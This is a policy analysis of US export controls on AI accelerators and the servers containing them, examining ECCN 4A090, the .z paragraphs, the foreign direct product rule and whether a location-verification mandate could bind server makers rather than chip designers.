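# Binding server makers through export controls on computers that contain AI chips

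## Chip designers, server makers and the reach of a hardware mandate

The United States restricts exports of the most capable AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 it has also restricted exports of computers that contain them. Some legislators and researchers want to add a hardware mandate, a legal requirement that AI hardware include a security or governance feature, such as a way to check which country a chip is in. Their proposals usually apply to the company that designs the chip, in most cases NVIDIA. A government could instead bind the company that builds the chip into a computer, such as Supermicro, Dell or HPE, or the company that ships the computer abroad. How much that would achieve depends on who handles an accelerator on its way to a data centre and what each of them controls.

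### From the designer to the data centre

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) divides the production of AI hardware, such as NVIDIA accelerators, into chip design, chip manufacturing and server assembly.

NVIDIA designs the accelerator, writes its firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip itself) and controls the cryptographic keys that let an outside party verify the chip's identity. Other companies manufacture the chip. In its annual report, NVIDIA (2026) names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as the foundries that turn its designs into silicon wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC does roughly 90 percent of that work, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain. The foundry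 and packaging companies know how many chips they have made and for which customer, but they do not control the firmware.

A packaged chip cannot run anything by itself. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test NVIDIA's final products, which NVIDIA sells as modules, larger subsystems or complete racks. A server maker adds host processors, power supplies, cooling and network cards to the modules. It also adds a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's board that monitors and manages the machine. The server maker therefore controls much of what surrounds the accelerator, and it usually knows who ordered the server. Carpinelli and colleagues distinguish companies that sell under their own brand, such as Dell, HPE and Lenovo, from those that build to another company's order, such as Quanta, Wiwynn and Inventec.

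At the end of the chain, a cloud company or another data-centre operator installs the rack and connects it to power and a network. From then on, the operator decides who can touch the machine and what software it runs.

In practice, AI chips reach end customers by several routes. When NVIDIA supplies a complete rack, it has already done part of the server maker's job. Some of its direct customers finish the build themselves and others hire an outside integrator, according to NVIDIA's *Segment Information*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes end customers who buy from the designer, from a server maker, or from one of many small resellers around the world, which get their stock from a few large distributors. Carpinelli and colleagues find assembly the hardest stage to trace, because a server has thousands of parts and the work takes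 place in Asia, in the United States and in countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. The chip designer, which has the most control over what a chip can do, may therefore know little about where it ended up.

### The export rules in brief

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules govern "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses, and many purely civilian goods. According to BIS's *Part 730*, only "a relatively small percentage" of exports under the EAR require a licence application. Under *Part 734*, the EAR cover US-origin goods wherever they are, as well as certain foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled US content or derive from specified US technology.

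To find out whether a product needs a licence, an exporter starts with its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a five-character code. According to BIS's *Classify your item*, the first digit gives the broad category, the letter gives the product group and the last three digits identify the entry. Category 3 is electronics and category 4 is computers. In October 2022 BIS (2022) created a matching pair of entries, 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers, assemblies and components that contain them. The destination, the buyer and the intended use then determine whether the exporter has to apply for a licence.

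BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and some already concern the physical handling of the hardware. In February 2026, the government allowed NVIDIA to sell small amounts of its H200 accelerator to specific Chinese customers but required the chips to be inspected in the United States before shipment.

Export controls provide no way of knowing where a chip is a year after it ships. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the controls assume somebody can verify the end user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, without providing a way to do either. BIS could send inspectors, but Avellar and Grunewald describe an agency with a relatively small budget and outdated technology. These limits explain the interest in hardware that can report on itself.

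### What a hardware mandate would ask for

Location verification is the most developed example. In the version that Avellar and Grunewald describe, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a challenge to the accelerator. The accelerator answers using a key that only it holds, which shows that the reply comes from that chip. The landmark measures how long the answer took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the signal moves at speed *v* and the round trip takes time *t*, the chip is at most *vt*/2 away. In optical fibre *v* is about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. A slow reply proves very little, because the network may be congested. The method can confirm that a chip is near an approved site, but it is much worse at showing where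 a missing chip has gone.

Researchers have built a rudimentary prototype of location verification for NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, and NVIDIA is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for a company of NVIDIA's size. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes how regulators could use the results to direct investigators and look for stolen or missing chips.

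Objections to timing checks concern reliability more than price. An owner can add delay to hide a chip's position, or use unusually fast private fibre to make it look closer to a landmark server than it is. An adversary who takes over a landmark server can fake the measurements. The checks also cannot locate chips while they sit in a warehouse or a shipping container. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection at all, and that large cloud companies rarely run every chip they own. A chip's failure to respond is therefore weak evidence of smuggling. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautiously favours timing checks. It judges that, with physical inspections to follow up leads, they would help enforcement at a feasible cost, but that their shortcomings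 have had too little attention.

Most of these plans give the work to the chip designer. Avellar and Grunewald assign it the firmware, the keys and the landmark servers. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, recommends that designers add software for location verification, while *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests requiring chip manufacturers to take on the more ambitious task of telling training from other uses. CSET would have a certified third party run the landmark servers. It considers BIS, the designers or trusted third parties, but not server makers, for the job of knowing where each chip is supposed to be. In Congress, the Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Negotiators were working in November 2026 to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

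There are good reasons to start with designers. They are few, they hold the keys, and a single firm supplies 86 percent of accelerators.

### Chips that a duty on designers can miss

A duty works only on a company that the government can penalise or that chooses to comply. BIS can act on its own to impose a civil penalty on a foreign firm, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to secure an indictment and then an extradition. A designer with no offices, assets or customers in the United States can ignore both. Even a designer with some US business may choose to lose that business rather than change its chips. Three groups of chips can fall outside a mandate for these or related reasons.

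NVIDIA's list of competitors includes foreign chip designers such as Huawei and the in-house teams of Alibaba and Baidu. US law may cover some of their products, but that does not give BIS a way to make Huawei's engineers write new firmware. CSIS also reports allegations that Huawei got around restrictions by obtaining more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A mandate might increase the use of foreign-designed chips. CSIS expects some buyers to turn to suppliers in Europe and Israel if they come to see American chips as instruments of US oversight, and NVIDIA has warned investors that licensing burdens already encourage customers in China and the Middle East to look for alternatives.

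**Chips already sold.** By the end of NVIDIA's 2026 fiscal year, its customers had deployed nearly 9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity with Blackwell chips alone. At roughly two kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of cooling and networking, that is more than four million chips. A cooperative designer can still change some of them through a firmware update, if the chip has suitable keys and the owner installs the update. Owners with something to hide have good reason not to install it. Breakdowns will not remove the older chips quickly either. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA accelerators at a US supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year.

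*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.) The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and investigative reporting alone account for nearly 300,000, which firmly supports the lower end of the range. The trade continues, and C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, traces current routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian transshipment. Most of the known cases involve NVIDIA, a designer well within reach of US law, so the weakness is not a lack of legal reach over the designer. If the duty applies only at export, a chip that a smuggler buys inside the United States may never receive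 the feature. Even if every chip has the feature, the smuggler can keep the machine offline.

These groups overlap. For example, an H100 that a broker diverted in 2024 is both already sold and outside authorised channels. The distinction still matters because changing which companies the mandate binds could help a great deal with one group but not at all with another.

### Moving the duty to the machine

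An accelerator has to be installed in a server before it can be used, whether NVIDIA or Huawei designed it. This is the main attraction of a mandate on server makers. For instance, BIS could allow the export of a server under 4A090 only if the server had an approved means of checking its location, regardless of who designed the accelerator inside. The duty would fall on the company that assembled or exported the server, which would not need to own the chip's design.

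Governments could also impose a duty further up the supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through packaging to installation, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 fabrication plants that such monitoring would have to cover. Those plants are far easier to supervise than the world's server workshops. But a foundry makes only what its customer has designed, so it can count chips and check who ordered them but cannot add a feature the designer left out. A server maker can choose some of the hardware around the chip.

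For the approach to cover a given accelerator, three conditions have to hold at once.

*The law must cover the server.* This condition is fairly easy to meet for a server built in California. It is harder to meet for one built in Taiwan or Malaysia, and harder still if a non-American company designed the accelerator. Whether the law covers a given server depends on how the EAR define a controlled computer and how far they extend to goods made abroad.

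*The chip must pass through a server maker that the mandate can reach.* The mandate can clearly reach a US brand. It may also reach a foreign contract manufacturer that depends on American parts or customers enough to fear losing them. But some chip designers build their own servers, and a reseller with loose modules can have a small firm unknown to regulators assemble them into servers.

That server maker must be able to fit something useful without the chip designer's help. The timing check depends on a secret key inside the accelerator, which the server maker does not hold. The server maker can put its own key on the server's board, but a check on the board establishes only where the board is. Data centres routinely remove accelerators from servers for repair, and the check no longer covers an accelerator once someone moves it to a different machine.

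## How ECCN 4A090 and the .z paragraphs define a controlled computer

A hardware mandate on server makers needs a legal description of the servers it covers. The EAR already contain one in the Commerce Control List, which catalogues the goods, software and technology that BIS controls. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text as of August 2026, lists AI servers under entry 4A090 or under one of several .z paragraphs in other entries. In either case, a server is controlled if it contains at least one sufficiently powerful chip.

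### What 4A090 covers

4A090.a covers any computer, electronic assembly or component containing chips, "any of which meets or exceeds the limits in 3A090.a". 4A090.b is identical except that it refers to 3A090.b, which covers somewhat weaker chips. Because of the words "any of which", a single qualifying chip makes the whole machine a controlled item.

"Computers" here include digital, analog and hybrid machines. The EAR define a component as something that is useful only as part of a larger product. They define an electronic assembly as a set of connected electronic parts, such as a circuit board, that performs a function and that a technician can replace as a unit. A board carrying several H100s therefore meets the 4A090 description before anyone installs it in a server. NVIDIA sells such boards itself, so a chip designer can also export 4A090 goods.

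The machine also has to be a general-purpose computer. BIS (2023) told companies that it does not classify specialised equipment such as network security appliances or DNA sequencers as computers. It told exporters to decide first whether a product is a computer, ignoring any AI chip or encryption inside. Routers and switches also fall outside 4A090, even if they contain a chip above the limits, although the entries for encryption equipment may cover some of them. A rack of accelerators sold for AI work is clearly a computer. But a mandate tied to 4A090 alone could miss an accelerator inside a specialised appliance, and it would give some companies a reason to call their product an appliance.

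One commenter objected that 4A090 was too broad because it covered civilian products that included a single advanced chip. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) cites an old interpretation in the EAR under which a bearing built into a machine "loses its identity as a bearing". The commenter wanted similar treatment for computers, as long as nobody had installed the chip to evade a licence requirement. BIS refused, because companies could then get round the chip controls by shipping the chips inside computers. It added that the chip changes the machine's technical characteristics, so the machine itself belongs in 4A090. This helps the case for a mandate on server makers, because the law already treats the finished server as a controlled product in its own right.

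The difference between .a and .b affects where an exporter needs a licence. The list shows a worldwide licence requirement for 4A090.a and a narrower one for 4A090.b, which applies to the United Arab Emirates and to groups of countries that include China. The worldwide requirement comes from a January 2025 BIS rule that expanded controls on the most powerful chips and computers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, so the list is a poor guide to where exporters need a licence in practice. The definition of a controlled computer does not depend on the destination.

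### How the .z paragraphs came about

Many computers already had an ECCN when BIS created 4A090 in October 2022. A server might belong in 5A002 because it encrypts data, or in 4A003 because it is unusually fast. BIS left these machines in their existing entries and applied the new licence requirements to items "identified elsewhere on the CCL" that met the 3A090 or 4A090 limits. The exporter of a 5A002 server with AI chips that met those limits now needed a licence for a reason not listed in that entry.

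Exporters called this approach unprecedented and, according to BIS's summary of their comments, warned that their compliance systems could not handle what amounted to two classifications for one product, and that this would cause mistakes. One asked for new ECCNs or paragraphs that inventory and shipping software could recognise. BIS agreed, and from 17 November 2023 it replaced the catch-all phrase with a .z paragraph in each of nine entries, seven for hardware and two for software.

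| ECCN | What the original entry covers |
|---|---|
| 3A001 | Certain chips and other electronic items |
| 4A003 | Digital computers with high combined performance |
| 4A004 | Unusual types of computer, such as optical computers |
| 4A005 | Systems for delivering or controlling intrusion software |
| 5A002 | Equipment with controlled encryption |
| 5A004 | Equipment for defeating or bypassing security |
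| 5A992 | Mass-market encryption equipment |
| 5D002 | Encryption and other security software |
| 5D992 | Mass-market encryption software |

For ordinary AI servers, the relevant ones are 4A003.z, 5A002.z and 5A992.z.

According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), a .z paragraph is supposed to keep a product's existing controls and add the AI-chip controls. The November 2023 text did not do this. Exporting a 4A003 computer normally required a licence for every country except Canada. But if the computer contained a 3A090 chip, it became a .z item, and the new text removed the older controls from .z items. The exporter then needed a licence only for the shorter list of countries in the AI-chip rule, so adding a more sensitive chip made the computer easier to export to much of the world.

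In April 2024 BIS issued a correction that restored the older controls and addressed a related loophole. Some licence exceptions, which allow shipments without an individual licence, were available for .z items. An exporter could have qualified for them by inserting an AI chip into a product that BIS already controlled for another reason. BIS made clear that the exporter must still meet the conditions attached to the product's original entry. An exporter of an encrypted server, for example, must satisfy the rules for encryption as well as those for AI chips.

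In its November 2023 rule, BIS left 4A090.b "reserved", meaning blank, even though another line of the same entry offered a licence exception for the computers that the paragraph should have described. These were computers containing mid-range chips, which already had an entry of their own. In its December 2023 answers, BIS told exporters to assess the computers anyway. The paragraph stayed blank for more than four months, until the missing text took effect on 4 April 2024 and BIS explained that it had reserved the paragraph "inadvertently". The paragraph was still in force in the August 2026 list.

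A mandate would have to refer to the whole family of entries. A rule that named only 4A090 would miss a server that belongs in 5A002.z because of its encryption. BIS now has a collective term, "advanced computing items", for 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z paragraphs, but it still received a question about whether its May 2026 enforcement guidance applied to .z items. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that it does, and gives 5A002.z.1.a as an example.

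The definition is also American. BIS said in 2023 that it would submit these controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export control lists. Unless those countries adopt the entries, a server maker in Taiwan or Malaysia has to classify its products by a US test that its own government may not use.

### Classifying a server with eight accelerators

Suppose a company wants to export a general-purpose server with eight identical accelerators. Each accelerator can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and has an 800-square-millimetre die, the piece of silicon that holds its circuits. These figures are close to those of NVIDIA's H100.

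The exporter begins with the total processing performance (TPP) of one chip. The formula in the eCFR text is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and they make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The formula has a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. A datasheet figure normally includes that factor already, so the exporter should not double it again. For the chip in the example, TPP is 1,000 × 16, or 16,000.

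Many accelerators run faster at lower precision. If this one can do 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the result is 2,000 × 8, again 16,000. Where the results differ, the highest one counts. Datasheets may also list a higher speed for "sparse" matrices, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros, but the exporter has to use the lower figure for dense matrices.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic silicon in square millimetres. In the example it is 16,000 / 800, or 20. Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts towards the area. BIS explains that memory on the logic die counts, but separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory do not. If a designer stacks one logic die on another, both areas count.

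A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their designers neither made nor marketed them for data centres. The exemption also covers the computers that contain them.

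With a TPP of 16,000, the example chip meets the threshold in the first row, so the exporter can ignore density. For chips with a lower TPP, density can determine whether 3A090 applies. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7 and falls under 3A090.a. If the die were 800 square millimetres, the density would be 2.5 and the chip would fall outside 3A090. A server maker may not know the die area of a chip it has bought. For one of the licence exceptions, BIS suggests that such an exporter authorise the agency to ask the designer, and adds that the agency probably has the figure already. BIS is less likely to have the figure for a chip from a Chinese designer.

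The server meets the limits of 4A090.a because it contains a 3A090.a chip, and it would still meet them with one accelerator instead of eight. The exporter still has to check whether the server also belongs in another entry. If it does, the right classification is that entry's .z paragraph.

Entry 4A003 covers digital computers with an Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) above 70 weighted teraflops. APP measures arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind that scientific simulations use. The exporter takes each processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplies it by 0.9 for a "vector processor" or 0.3 for any other, and adds the results for all the processors that share memory. If each of the eight accelerators in the example can perform 60 trillion 64-bit operations per second and has a weight of 0.3, the total is 8 × 60 × 0.3, or 144, and the server belongs in 4A003.z.1.a.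 But the designers of some AI chips give up most of the 64-bit speed to make room for low-precision arithmetic. If each accelerator could perform only 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, the total would be 2.4, and 4A003 would not apply.

It is harder to judge whether the encryption controls cover a server. 5A002 covers computers that use strong encryption to keep data confidential, but it exempts general-purpose servers whose security functions use only published or commercial standards. Those functions must also be built into a mass-market processor, be built into an operating system that is itself outside the encryption controls, or serve only to operate and maintain the machine. A plain server may meet these conditions, but one with an additional encryption card may not, in which case it would belong in 5A002.z.1.a.

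If BIS's rules treat the product as mass-market encryption equipment, it belongs in 5A992.z.1 instead. Mass-market products must be on general sale from stock, buyers must be able to find the price without consulting the supplier, and users must be able to install the products without much help. BIS can also consider the price and the technical skill required. A workstation with one powerful accelerator could plausibly qualify, but a liquid-cooled rack that a server maker builds to order and installs with its own engineers would have trouble qualifying.

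If none of the other entries applies, the server stays in 4A090.a. Two versions of the same model can therefore have different ECCNs if their network cards differ. The choice of entry makes no difference to a hardware mandate that refers to all advanced computing items, because the 3A090.a chip already brings the server within that definition.

### Many weak chips in one machine

The test applies to each chip separately, so a powerful computer made of weak chips can fall outside 4A090. A computer with 100 chips, each with a TPP of 1,500, has a combined TPP of 150,000. That is more than 31 times 4,800, the limit at which a single chip makes a computer a 4A090 item. The computer is still not a 4A090 item, because each chip is below 1,600, the lowest figure in any row of the table.

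NVIDIA designed the H20 for Chinese customers after BIS tightened the thresholds in 2023. The chip's peak of 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit, and its density of about 2.9 is just under the limit of 3.2. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of almost 19,000, more than an H100's, and still falls outside 4A090. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA directly that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, but did not change the definition.

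The H20's large, fast memory also made it useful for running AI models, but memory does not help bring a server within 4A090. Paragraph 3A090.c controls high-bandwidth memory that an exporter ships separately, but 4A090 has no matching paragraph for computers, and BIS has excluded the memory limit from the .z classifications.

The machine with 100 chips has only slightly more arithmetic performance than nine H100s, but its owner has to power, cool and connect 100 packages. Cutting one large processor into several small dies inside one package does not lower its TPP, because TPP is summed over all the processing units on the integrated circuit. The gap is most useful to buyers who cannot get better chips and are willing to pay for space and electricity, which describes many customers of Chinese chip designers.

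The older 4A003 test shows that a rule can add up the performance of several processors. BIS told a commenter who found the two measures inconsistent that 3A090 and 4A090 concern the performance of a single chip, while APP describes performance across several. But APP is a poor substitute for TPP. It counts a processor that cannot handle 64-bit floating-point numbers as zero, so 100 chips made only for 8-bit arithmetic would add nothing to a computer's APP. It also leaves out processors that communicate only over a local network, so a hall of linked servers does not count as one computer.

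A second existing entry, 4A994.l, covers computers with chips below the 3A090 limits that still meet a lower limit in entry 3A991.p. Here too, the limits apply to each chip separately. The controls on 4A994 are light because they rest only on anti-terrorism grounds and affect a handful of destinations. A mandate could refer to 4A994.l if legislators wanted to include weaker accelerators, but it would then cover far more machines, many of them of little interest for AI.

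Legislators could also add a test based on the total TPP of the accelerators in a server. This would cover the machine with 100 weak chips and the server with eight H20s. But it is hard to define where one machine ends. A server maker could sell four small servers instead of one large one, and the customer could connect them with the network equipment that a data centre needs anyway. Splitting a server is much cheaper than redesigning a chip. The new test would work best alongside the present one, so that a small server with a single powerful accelerator is still controlled.

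### A definition that does not depend on the designer

Neither 4A090 nor the .z paragraphs mention the company that designed the chip or its nationality. A note to 3A090 lists the kinds of processor that can qualify, including graphics processors, neural processors, programmable chips and chips built for a single customer's purpose. An accelerator from Huawei or Alibaba meets the definition if its TPP and density are high enough, just as one from NVIDIA would. Whether US law applies to the server that contains it is a separate question of jurisdiction.

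The designer's identity does matter in one provision. Because foundries and packaging companies may not know how a customer's chip will perform, the EAR require them to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centres. They can overcome the presumption with a datasheet or statement from an approved or authorised designer. Until 31 December 2026, designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries count as authorised if they agree to provide information that the foundry passes on to BIS. Companies that are located in China or have a Chinese parent do not qualify. A foundry can also overcome the presumption by showing that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, if it packages the chip itself outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo.

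This presumption concerns what counts as sufficient evidence, and the performance thresholds are the same for every chip. It applies only to foundries and packaging companies, so a server maker that buys finished accelerators has to use those chips' actual TPP and performance density.

That can be difficult for a foreign chip because, under the rule, a chip's speed is the highest value its manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. NVIDIA has commercial reasons to publish high numbers, but a designer that wants to keep its customers' servers outside 4A090 may publish a low figure or none. For a mandate to cover foreign accelerators in practice, BIS would need to test some chips itself or require server makers to do so.

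### Servers that ship without their accelerators

A server maker can sell a machine with empty slots and leave the customer to add the accelerators. 4A090.a and 4A090.b apply to computers "containing" a qualifying chip, so on a plain reading they don't cover the empty server. It may still fall under 4A003 or 4A994 because of its host processors, or under 5A002 because of its encryption, but not under a .z paragraph.

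A server maker would have a strong case that an empty chassis is outside 4A090, because the paragraphs under the heading list only items that contain the chips. The argument for a wider reading is that the heading also mentions "related equipment" for the computers it describes, and a chassis that fits nothing except eight high-end accelerators could be called related equipment.

BIS has come closest to addressing the point in an answer about technical know-how. Entry 4E001 controls the technology needed to bring a computer up to the 3A090 limits. BIS said that this upgrade could be a "relatively unsophisticated step, such as inserting a card in a slot", and that it would consider the step "development" or "production". A company that adds the accelerators abroad is thus producing a 4A090 computer. If the company later exports the machine, it must itself comply with any mandate on 4A090 exports,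 provided that US law reaches it.

NVIDIA accelerators shipped separately from the server are still controlled, as 3A090 chips or 4A090 boards. The gap is more serious for foreign accelerators. An American server maker could export an empty chassis to a customer in China, who could then install Huawei accelerators that the server maker never handled. The server maker would not have shipped a 4A090 item, so a mandate based on 4A090 would require nothing of it.

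Other export rules might still apply. BIS restricts exports for use in Chinese supercomputers, whatever the ECCN of the individual parts, but this rule depends on what the exporter knows about the customer's plans. In 2023 a commenter warned BIS that the operator of a Chinese computer installation could quietly upgrade it with parts from other suppliers, soon making a statement about its use outdated. The same problem arises with empty servers.

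Legislators could close much of this gap by covering servers based on what they are built to hold. The Commerce Control List already takes a similar approach to older high-performance computers. 4A003.c covers certain separately shipped electronic assemblies whose design allows them to combine processors beyond the APP limit. It exempts assemblies for products whose "maximum configuration" stays below the limit. A mandate could borrow that phrase and cover any server that would meet the 4A090 test with its slots full. The maker would then have to fit the required security feature to the chassis before export, even if it never handled the accelerators. Ordinary servers with a few general-purpose expansion slots would need an exemption, since many can take at least one powerful accelerator card.

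## When a foreign-made server or a foreign-designed chip falls under US export law

A server built in Taiwan around a Korean accelerator can fit the description in ECCN 4A090 and still fall outside US export law. The ECCN classifies the machine, but BIS must also have jurisdiction over it, which the regulations call being "subject to the EAR". Even if the server is subject to the EAR, the seller may not need a licence for a particular buyer and country. A hardware mandate written into the EAR could cover only servers within BIS's jurisdiction.

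### Location, origin and US content

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (August 2026 text) puts everything inside the United States under the EAR, including goods in transit between foreign countries. The designer's nationality makes no difference, so if a Korean accelerator arrives in California for assembly into a server, the company that sends the finished server abroad is exporting an item subject to the EAR. A server made in California is of US origin, so it remains covered when its first foreign owner resells it.

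A foreign-made server can fall under the EAR because of the American parts inside it. For most destinations this happens when those parts make up more than 25 percent of the server's value. For a few embargoed destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10 percent. The seller counts only "controlled" content, which means US-origin parts that would themselves need a licence for the server's destination:

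US content (%) = 100 × value of controlled US-origin parts / value of the server

Suppose a Taiwanese company sells a $300,000 server to a customer in Malaysia. The server contains $90,000 of accelerators made in Arizona, which need a licence for Malaysia, and $30,000 of other American parts that do not. Only the accelerators count as controlled content, so the share is 90,000 / 300,000, or 30 percent, and the server is subject to the EAR.

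If TSMC had made the same accelerators in Taiwan, the controlled content would normally be zero. The calculation covers US-origin goods, and BIS states that technology used to design a foreign-made product is not part of its content, so NVIDIA's design work in California adds nothing to the total. The content test is a weak basis for a mandate because a server can depend entirely on American engineering and still contain almost no American goods.

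BIS can remove the threshold for particular products. It has long done so for certain fast foreign-made computers that contain controlled US-origin chips and are going to certain countries. But for most AI servers built abroad, jurisdiction depends on the technology behind them.

### The advanced computing foreign direct product rule

A foreign direct product rule puts certain foreign-made goods under US law because they were made using American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. The EAR have several of these rules. The one for AI hardware is section 734.9(h), which has a product test and a destination test.

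To pass the product test, an item must be in 3A090, 4A090 or one of the .z paragraphs for hardware (the rule also covers some related technology). It must also have one of two links to American technology:

- The item is the "direct product" of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and appears in a list of ECCNs.
- The plant that made the item, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software.

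A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine built with listed American technology can therefore bring a foundry's advanced accelerators under the rule, even if a Korean company designed them and the foundry is in Taiwan. The rule requires no percentage calculation. Because advanced foundries rely heavily on American equipment, the rule will cover almost any accelerator they make that meets the 3A090 limits.

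Whether US export law covers the finished server is less clear. BIS's rule for chipmaking equipment, section 734.9(k), covers a foreign-made machine merely because it contains a chip from a plant with the required link to US technology. Section 734.9(h) does not have that wording. On a strict reading, it covers a server assembled abroad only if the server maker used listed American designs, software or equipment to produce it.

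Most foreign-made AI servers probably fall under the rule, because its list includes lightly controlled computer and electronics technology, and a company building around NVIDIA's modules is likely to use NVIDIA's design files. A Taiwanese company that designs its own boards for a Korean accelerator would have a better argument that its servers fall outside the rule. BIS would still have jurisdiction over the accelerator on its way to the factory, but that would be an awkward basis for regulating the server. Copying the "contains" wording into section 734.9(h) would remove the doubt.

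The destination test used to matter much more. It covered products going to listed groups of countries or to companies headquartered there. It also covered a chip if the supplier knew it would go into a computer bound for one of those countries, so a foundry could not avoid the rule by sending chips for a Chinese customer to a server factory in Taiwan.

The current version covers products destined for "any location worldwide" and chips that will go into a computer destined for any location. The computer must not be EAR99, the label for goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list. A 4A090 server meets this condition because it is on the list. The test still requires "knowledge", which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, but this is easy to satisfy now that any destination counts. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting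 GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it revised the rules in November 2026.

### Passing the information down the supply chain

A server maker may not know which machines a foundry used, so BIS offers a model certificate. An official at the foundry, or at any other company in the supply chain, signs a statement that a product would be subject to the EAR if a later sale fell within one of the direct product rules. The server maker can keep the statement and give its own customers a similar one.

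The certificate is voluntary, and BIS warns that having one does not excuse a company from making its own checks. In August 2026 the form's paragraph on advanced computing still used the old list of destinations, so a company that relied on the form alone could wrongly conclude that an accelerator going into a server for Germany was outside the rule.

A mandate could require such certificates from anyone who supplies accelerators to a server maker. This would help most with small or foreign designers, because a server maker is least likely to know their manufacturing arrangements.

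### Where a server needs a licence in late 2026

BIS introduced a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025. The requirement was unenforced but stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it.

The delay caused confusion about an older rule, the headquarters test. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced computing items to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (BIS's Country Group D:5), wherever the company itself is. A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Ireland, for example, counts as a Chinese buyer. The January 2025 rule had moved this requirement into the same part of the regulations as the worldwide licence requirement, and exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing both. BIS's *Guidance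 Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that the headquarters test still applied.

The November rule also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restored the earlier requirements for groups D:1 and D:4, which cover countries of concern for national security and missile technology.

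For a 4A090.a server, the main requirements are now:

| Destination or buyer | Licence required? |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and other D:5 countries | Yes |
| A company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, except for qualifying US-headquartered companies |
| Other countries in groups D:1 and D:4 | Generally yes |
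| Countries outside these groups, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Not because of the destination alone |

A new control on data centres adds to these requirements. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the hardware will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which equals 750 accelerators with a TPP of 16,000 each, or about 94 servers with eight of these accelerators each. The threshold also applies across several data centres if their operator has linked them to work as one.

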